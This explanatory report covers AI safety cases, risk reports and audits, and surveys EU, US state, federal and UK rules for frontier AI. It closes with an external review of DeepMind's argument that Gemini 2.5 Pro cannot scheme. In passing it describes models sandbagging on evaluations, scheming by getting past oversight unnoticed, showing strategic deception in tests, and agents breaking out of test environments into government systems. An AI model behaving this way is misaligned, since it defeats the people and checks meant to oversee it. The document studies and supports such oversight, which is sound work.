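# Safety cases and evaluation reports for AI systems: what they establish for regulators and auditors

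## The documents, their authors and their recipients

AI developers write safety cases, evaluation reports and risk reports to explain why they consider a system safe enough to build, use or release, or to present the test results behind that judgement. They address these documents to regulators and auditors, and often publish a shortened version. Most of the documents concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and most deal with severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging the work of the company running it.

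Outsiders depend on these documents because the developer holds most of the evidence. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is based on that fact. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. A document's recipient is the regulator, auditor or other body to which the developer addresses it.

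### Who writes what, and for which decision

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives it four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The developer writes the case ahead of a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and then it goes to the decision-maker, which may be the company's board or a regulator that grants licences. In some industries the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The developer pays for the analysis and writing. The regulator's costs come later and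 can be high, because each case needs its own review and considerable judgement.

An evaluation report is narrower and describes the tests run on a model, their methods and their results. Developers write many of these reports and publish them when they release a model, often inside a longer document called a system card. Outside testers write others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* holds 78 reports, one per model, and the entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon gives a 5.7% chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons breaks the model's safeguards within one attempt. Whether 5.7% is acceptable depends on what an attacker gains from a break, who has access, and what other barriers stand in the way. This is why Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case lists the evaluation report as one of five items of evidence, alongside others such as expert consultation and a forecast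 of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities.

In a risk report, a developer argues from evaluations and other evidence to a stated level of risk. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first tried the form in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk from misaligned autonomous actions by its models as very low but not fully negligible. The company now expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, and assesses safeguards as well as abilities. Of the four risks it considers, it rates the one from novel chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty" and the other three as very low, adding "but not negligible" for two of them. Anthropic concludes that its development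 and deployment of AI to date pass a cost-benefit test for society. The report is only partly intended for regulators. Anthropic notes that the document may meet some legal requirements and that it will handle the rest in separate filings.

A risk report is based on a safety framework, which is the developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model crosses one. Buhl and colleagues point out that, to make a safety case, the developer must show that a model stays below the thresholds and also explain why staying below them keeps the risk acceptable.

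The public and the auditor may read different versions of a document because the developer can redact it, removing passages before publishing it or passing it on. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) cut text that could aid misuse or reveal commercial secrets. It gave the full version to an internal review team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate.

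The last type of document is the audit report, which records an outside party's check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. The closest current examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which vary considerably in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. These reviews help readers who cannot see the evidence decide how far to believe the developer, so it matters who pays the reviewer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic includes independence among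 its requirements, meaning that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

### From a claim down to its evidence

A safety case is written to support one statement, called its top-level claim. This claim is usually too broad to test, so the author splits it into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps splitting until each one is supported by evidence a reviewer can inspect.

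- **Top-level claim:** Heron, offered through the website, will not enable an unskilled person to carry out a severe cyberattack.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** Every severe attack requires the attacker to spread from one machine across a whole network. *Evidence:* a study of past attacks and a panel of security experts.
  - **Sub-claim 2:** An unskilled person using Heron cannot do this. *Evidence:* an evaluation report on 200 attempts against practice networks, none successful.
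  - **Sub-claim 3:** Users cannot make Heron much more capable after release. *Evidence:* the website gives no access to the model's internals, and a repeat of the tests with better software tools also produced no success.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference between them. Sub-claim 2 could face all three kinds. If a security researcher films a novice using Heron to take over a real network, there is reason to doubt the claim itself. If the logs show that the test software crashed in 60 of the 200 attempts, the evidence is weaker. If the testers let Heron work alone, the inference is in doubt, because all 200 failures may be genuine and still reveal little about what a person could do by working with the model and supplying the step it misses. This last kind is the easiest to overlook because the evaluation report contains no errors.

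Real documents have the same structure on a larger scale. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its assessment of misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims. One of them, that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, has four sub-claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training these particular models received and direct tests of their behaviour. Another, that the company's list of threats is sufficient, serves the same purpose as Heron's sub-claim 1. Anthropic also names some defeaters of its own argument, including the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

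Researchers have not settled how exact the top-level claim should be. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A wording such as "very low but not negligible" is much harder to refute. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute count the wording of the top-level claim among the field's open problems. Among them, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

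Heron's case is an inability argument, which means it rests on the claim that the model could not cause the harm even if someone, or the model itself, tried. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that barriers such as filters, monitoring and access limits will stop it. In a trust argument, the developer also accepts that the model has the ability but claims that it will not use its abilities to cause catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to move away from inability arguments as models become more dangerous. This is awkward because ordinary capability tests support inability arguments more directly than the other two.

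### How far a test result should move a reader

Heron failed 200 times. How much more confident should that make a reviewer? The answer depends on how probable the same result would have been if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio expresses this: it is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when one writes probabilities as odds. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*:

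$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose the reviewer initially thinks sub-claim 2 is 75% likely to be true, which is odds of 3 to 1. If it is true, the probability of an unbroken run of failures is, say, 0.9 rather than 1, because graders make mistakes and weak models sometimes get lucky. If it is false, the probability is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the posterior odds are 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%.

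This conclusion depends almost entirely on the 0.1 probability that a capable Heron would produce a clean result. A capable model can fail a test because evaluators did too little to bring out its best performance (poor elicitation) or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). If the testers tried only briefly, the probability of a capable Heron producing the same clean result might be 0.6. The ratio then drops to 1.5 and the posterior odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The results table in the evaluation report would look identical in both cases, so the reviewer could only tell which ratio to use from the account of the methods.

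The result also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who gave the sub-claim odds of 1 to 9 and accepts the stronger ratio of 9 arrives at even odds without making an error. One well-supported sub-claim is also not enough to establish the whole case. If all three had odds of 27 to 1 and were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 90%. These figures are illustrative. Real ones are hard to obtain, and the AI Security Institute's researchers also list quantifying confidence in a safety argument as an open problem.

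### How the safety case came to AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before then, companies assured safety by following design rules, and many industries continued to do so long afterwards. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a company could obey every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. The offshore oil industry adopted the safety case after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, and the method spread to aviation, rail and defence. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

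Safety cases began to be used for frontier AI in 2024. Feakins and colleagues trace this to two papers, the one by Buhl and colleagues and *Safety Cases* by Clymer and colleagues. The bibliography of *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists at least four more from that year, including a template for arguing that a model cannot mount cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, criticize the AI versions for leaving out much of the original practice. In their field, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering choices made throughout its development, not because the test flights ended without a crash. They warn of "paper safety", an old trade term for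 a safety case that is produced only to approve a decision already made.

Developers publish risk reports and system cards far more often than anything they call a safety case, although Google DeepMind has written one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a governance framework that maps its practices onto Californian and European legal requirements. That September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company called for a requirement of structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of auditing companies' claims about risk, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Anthropic's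 numbered claims of August partly provide the structure she wants, but they are not standardised, and a claim that some harm is "somewhat unlikely" is hard to refute.

### True, supported, acted upon

A recipient can get different answers when asking whether a document's conclusion is true, whether the document supports that conclusion, and, looking back, whether anyone acted on it.

In its February report, for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A recipient who checked only whether the conclusion was true would have accepted a weak document and had no reason to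 expect a better one next time. A careful document can also reach a false conclusion, because about one in 28 of the claims that deserve 27 to 1 odds of being true is false.

In its November review of the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A recipient deciding whether to permit a release would care most about the level of risk, while one checking whether a developer follows its own framework would care about the threshold.

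Whether a recipient acts on a document depends on the recipient's powers and habits as much as on the document. Buhl and colleagues describe one possible regime in which developers must submit safety cases to a regulator that cannot penalise them or restrict deployment. The regulator would learn from the submissions and might write better rules later, but the quality of a safety case would not affect whether the system was released. Uptake is an identifiable change in a recipient's decision or conduct because of a submission. An acknowledgement of receipt does not count, and neither does an approval that the recipient would have given anyway.

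## What developers must submit and what recipients may demand

Laws can differ in how much a safety document constrains the developer. A duty to publish requires the developer to write the document and make it available. A duty to follow also requires the developer to do what the document describes. A power to reject lets the recipient find the document or the safeguards inadequate, and then delay, restrict or undo what the developer is doing.

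Suppose Heron's developer promises in its safety framework to make 200 attempts against practice networks before every release. The developer breaches a duty to publish the framework if it keeps it private, and a duty to follow the framework if it releases the next version after 50 attempts. If it makes all 200 attempts but again lets Heron work alone, it has met both duties, even though this leaves a gap in the evidence. Only a recipient with the power to reject could hold up the release because of that gap.

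California, New York and Illinois have imposed the two duties. The European Commission has a power close to rejection. Britain has no equivalent statute, and the White House relies on companies' promises.

| Regime | What the developer produces, and when | Who receives it | Is it public? | What the recipient may do if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Safety framework; Model Report before a model goes on the market | European AI Office | Mostly not; summaries in some cases | Demand documents, test the model, request corrective measures up to a recall |
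| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework; transparency report by the time of release; summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for the summaries | Yes, with redactions; the summaries are confidential | Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; the office may write further reporting rules |
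| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | As in California; audit report published with redactions | Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| White House accord (voluntary) | A roadmap for safety controls and an external auditor, both by 31 December 2026 | An independent committee of the company's own board | The roadmap only | Nothing |
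| United Kingdom | Nothing by law; access to models by agreement | AI Security Institute | Not applicable | Nothing in statute |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest obligations for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", a class meant to contain only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Act states the obligations in general terms, and the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's 2025 Code of Practice turns them into specific steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods.

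The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover only 5 to 15 providers. In an accompanying statement, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the arithmetic threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to narrow the class. Otherwise, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to read far more reports than the drafters planned for.

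A signatory must first write a safety framework. The provider must justify its criteria for judging a risk acceptable, define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. None of the three American states requires such a forecast. The provider must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model poses systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

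The provider must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before the model reaches the market. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, the report details how the provider identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. Commitment 7 of the chapter requires the provider to explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and to name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Of the documents these regimes require, the Model Report is the closest to a safety case, because the provider must argue for a conclusion as well as list what it did.

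The provider must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can expose a common fault but may miss a rarer one. If the test software crashed in 60 of Heron's 200 attempts, five random samples would have about an 84% chance of including at least one crash. If a fault affected only 10 attempts, the chance would fall to about 23%, so the AI Office would have good reason to use its right to ask for more samples.

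The provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and compares the result with its own criteria. If the result falls short, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The provider records the outcome in the Model Report and does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve it.

The European Commission also lets the level of detail vary with the risk. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers keep too much discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. One example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it treated the model as able but unwilling to do the task. That choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but nothing obliged the company to present it as a choice rather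 than a routine part of the method. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where such judgements arise, so that every provider would have to justify its choices at the same points. The list would make reports easier to compare, but it would not give the AI Office a standard for deciding which justifications are good enough.

Outsiders see little of what developers submit. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what the AI Office receives, and signatories publish summaries only when doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk.

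Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the obligations. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluations of a model under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93. The Future of Life Institute includes recalls among the possible actions. If a provider refuses a request for corrective measures, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

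An official who finds the argument in a Model Report unconvincing can therefore act, but usually only after release, because the report is not due until the model goes on the market. This delay may be tolerable for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch it off. Acting after release offers much weaker protection when the provider has let people download the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, because the copies cannot be recalled.

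The power also depends on having staff who can understand the reports. The experts who drafted the chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, hire technical specialists faster and pay them more. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has since proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, so officials could see evidence before a provider arranges it into a document.

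### California

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

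California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework every year.

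California's law lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer set its own standards. For example, a developer must describe its thresholds, but it may set them wherever it likes and change them later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Because the developer must also follow its framework, it has a reason to write vaguely if it is worried about lawsuits. If Heron's developer promised "appropriate testing" instead of 200 attempts, it could hardly break the promise.

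Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and its other steps under the framework. It may publish all this in a system card. The law requires only summaries of the assessments, so it gives readers no right to the full evaluation report or the logs behind it.

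A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office in writing. The public does not receive these summaries. They matter because a company may use its strongest model for months before any customer sees it, and a transparency report is due only when others get access.

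The office, however, receives only a summary and has no right under SB 53 to demand the assessment itself. The legislature required the office to review the reports it receives of critical safety incidents, which developers must file within 15 days of discovery, but not the internal-use summaries. Probably nobody outside the company will read a summary closely unless an official at the office does, because Californians cannot obtain the summaries through a public records request and the office's annual report covers only incidents.

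A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. The developer decides what to redact, and the law does not provide for anyone to check that decision beforehand.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can also object to a document that is not "compliant", which presumably covers a framework that leaves out one of the ten subjects. A framework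 that addresses all ten badly is much harder to challenge. No state official can use SB 53 to hold back a release. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company to which it applies.

Published assessments disagree about how much checking this system allows. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes SB 53 as an approach that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". By contrast, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports ARI, since it grants no right to inspect a company or test a model and requires no audit. It does protect employees who assess and manage critical safety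 risks from retaliation if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General. If the company breaks these protections, the employee can sue and ask a court for an injunction. Employees' reports are a source of evidence, but they depend on someone inside the company deciding to speak.

The Carnegie paper presents the law as a first step, meant mainly to generate evidence for later policy. It says much depends on choices California is still making, including how detailed frameworks must be, which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that the state build up the wider supply of evaluators and assessors. Three of the people involved have since joined organizations the law affects: one author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group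 has joined OpenAI.

### New York

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, with the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same computing-power and revenue thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

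The differences mostly favour the recipient. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's wording gives an official stronger grounds to object to an empty passage. In New York, the internal-use summaries go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months needs that office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give notice. The New York office may also pass the summaries to other parts of government, so an official who does not understand one can send it to someone who might. SB 53 provides for such sharing only for incident reports and whistleblowers' reports.

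New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. The office can penalise a company $1,000 a day for filing false information or failing to file, but it cannot turn a company away because its model is dangerous.

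The most important difference may be the power to make rules. California's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The New York office can implement the whole Act by regulation, and the legislature invited it to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as having developers send their frameworks directly to the office. If the office finds in its first year that the summaries are not detailed enough to be useful, it can try to demand more without a new law.

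### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, repeats most of the Californian duties and adds the first American requirement for an independent audit of large frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to undergo an audit begin a year later. The bill text is a reliable guide to the enacted law, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a House vote of 110 to 0 and lists no House amendments to the Senate's version.

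From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, and discloses its methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other.

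The bill text limits such an audit to compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements, but not incident reporting. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the Act's obligations. The auditor does not have to say whether any model is safe. In Heron's case, an auditor would check that the developer made the 200 attempts it promised, but the developer could pass without showing that 200 solitary attempts were a sensible test.

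The ban on misleading statements may nevertheless bring the auditor closer to assessing whether a developer's safety claims are sound. Suppose Heron's developer announces that the tests rule out severe cyberattacks by unskilled users. To decide whether the company complied with the section, the auditor has to consider whether that statement was materially misleading, which requires looking at how the testers ran the attempts. The law allows an ambitious auditor to go further and examine the reasoning in a risk report, but it also allows a cautious one to note only that the developer spoke in good faith. The first few audits will probably do much to determine which approach becomes standard.

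Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The auditor has a right to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. Illinois officials may request access to the audit report, but only with the same redactions. However, the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from public disclosure, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some, though the Act does not specify how.

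A developer in Illinois commits a violation by skipping the audit, but not by receiving an unfavorable one. No Illinois official can order a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or withdraw a model. The report could still lead to a penalty if it documents that the developer failed to follow its own framework, which is a violation. This at least answers part of ARI's complaint about California, where the Attorney General has to learn of a breach by other means.

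Developers must also find auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), written for companies that will have to comply, predicts that there will be few candidates because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

### Federal promises and bills

The American federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. Latham & Watkins notes that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that contains four safety commitments but no dates.

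The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

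None of these commitments obliges a company to send the government a document. The deadline is for hiring an auditor, and as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 30 December, before the auditor had examined anything. A committee within the company reviews compliance. If it is dissatisfied, it can press the management, whereas the White House can only complain or try to change the law. The accord may still have value, since it gives six large companies a reason to engage auditors a year before Illinois requires it.

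The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and had not previously backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The bill was pending when CBS reported this in mid-September 2026.

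A federal law could strengthen or weaken state requirements, depending on its terms. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois lets developers follow a federal regime instead of its own only if the state has designated the federal regime as substantially equivalent or stricter, including on independent audits. A federal statute that copied California's duties and preempted state law would therefore eliminate Illinois's audit requirement, the only one now in law. ARI wrote its critique of SB 53 to oppose the law's adoption as a federal standard.

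### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government bodies for testing frontier models, but it has no statute to enforce, so it tests a company's model only when the company agrees. Anthropic did not give it access to the model Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes, and the institute had no legal power to require it.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British law and policy, including a lack of statutory powers for model access. Others concern independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, controls on internal deployment and training, and mandatory incident reporting. The committee's concern is partly economic. It argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it,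 and that recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems, have damaged that trust.

The government has not committed itself. In September, before the report appeared, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the missing "power to stop" separately from the missing power of access. With only a right of access, the institute could test a model and conclude that it was too dangerous to release, but it would still have to ask the company to hold the model back.

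## Reviewing the argument of a safety case

The power to reject a safety case is useful only if the recipient can tell a sound argument from a weak one. Safety engineers routinely start by establishing which decision the case supports and what exactly the developer claims. They then obtain a description of the system, its setting and the period for which the case holds. They draw up their own account of what could go wrong before relying on the developer's. After that, they check each inference, list the defeaters, write counter-cases (structured arguments that the case fails) and judge how much doubt remains. This order saves effort because a problem in the early steps can make the later ones pointless.

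Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in the spring of 2025, has been through such a review. The company published the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025). Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues published their review in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Some had never worked on a safety case before.

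The review uses Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical engineering. Its standard is "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield co-wrote the review, so it is partly a demonstration of his own method.

### The argument under review

Google DeepMind set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. This is an inability argument, so it does not depend on whether the model has such aims. It turns on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get past oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. Let *H* stand for "the model could cause severe harm", *S* for "it has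 stealth at the level of the most skilled humans" and *A* for "it has basic situational awareness". As Barrett and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument runs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&H \rightarrow (S \land A) \\
&\neg S \lor \neg A \\
&\therefore\ \neg H
\end{aligned}
$$

The argument is that severe harm would require both abilities and the model lacks at least one of them, so it could not cause severe harm. This is logically valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to dispute a premise or the meaning of the terms.

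For the first premise, Google DeepMind relied on published research about situational awareness and on a comparison with human employees. It argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI under comparable oversight would have to hide its actions as well as those people do. For the second premise, the company ran five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests. In one awareness test, a setting limits how much text the model can produce at a time, and the model must notice the limit and change the setting to finish its task. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed many of the awareness tests and did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests.

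Barrett and colleagues praise the company for laying out the argument clearly, publishing the tests and listing many of the weaknesses itself. Few developers have given outsiders this much to examine.

### The decision and the claim

The reviewers could not find out which decision the case was for. Google DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests it played some part in the release, but it may also have been exploratory research. The reviewers listed 14 purposes the company might have had, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 describes its misalignment thresholds as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those thresholds.

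Google DeepMind nevertheless used the argument in a later judgement. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. The company concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It again called the approach exploratory in the same report. A recipient has good reason to hold an argument to more than a research standard if the developer uses it to discount a worrying test result. The simplest remedy is to ask the developer to state in writing which decision the case supports.

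Barrett's team judged the safety case as if a release depended on it, so their findings are useful to a regulator. Some of the findings are harsh, though, if Phuong and her colleagues only meant to propose a method.

The reviewers also had trouble with the wording of the top-level claim, which varies within the paper. In the diagram, Google DeepMind claims that a given model, used in a given setting, "could not cause severe harm" even if misaligned. The abstract says "almost certainly incapable", and the text limits the claim to harm through scheming. A misaligned model that caused severe harm without hiding anything would contradict the diagram but not the text. After Phuong clarified the claim, the reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate, because Google DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, though,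 the case is partly a safeguards argument, so the company needs evidence that the oversight works, in addition to evidence about the model.

Google DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, though in a separate paper it described the term as harm on a scale that significantly affects humanity. That description excluded a self-driving car crash, included existential catastrophes and left society to judge everything in between. Barrett and colleagues reply that nobody can review a case without knowing which harms it is supposed to rule out. They draw on New York's RAISE Act and a British government risk scale to set their own threshold at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

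### The system, its setting and how long the case holds

"Gemini 2.5 Pro" could refer to the language model alone, or also to the software that assembles its instructions, the memory it keeps between sessions, the tools it can use and the people who supervise it. Google DeepMind did not specify which it meant, so the reviewers drew up their own description of the system, with eleven components, and concluded that the company had tested only the language model. The difference matters most for situational awareness, because a model that fails to discover a fact about its surroundings during a test may receive that fact in its instructions once deployed.

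The setting was equally unclear. The company said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. The company also did not say which teams would use the model, for which tasks, or who would check its work. A safety claim about a few researchers using a chat window needs much less support than one about agents that can change software used by billions of people.

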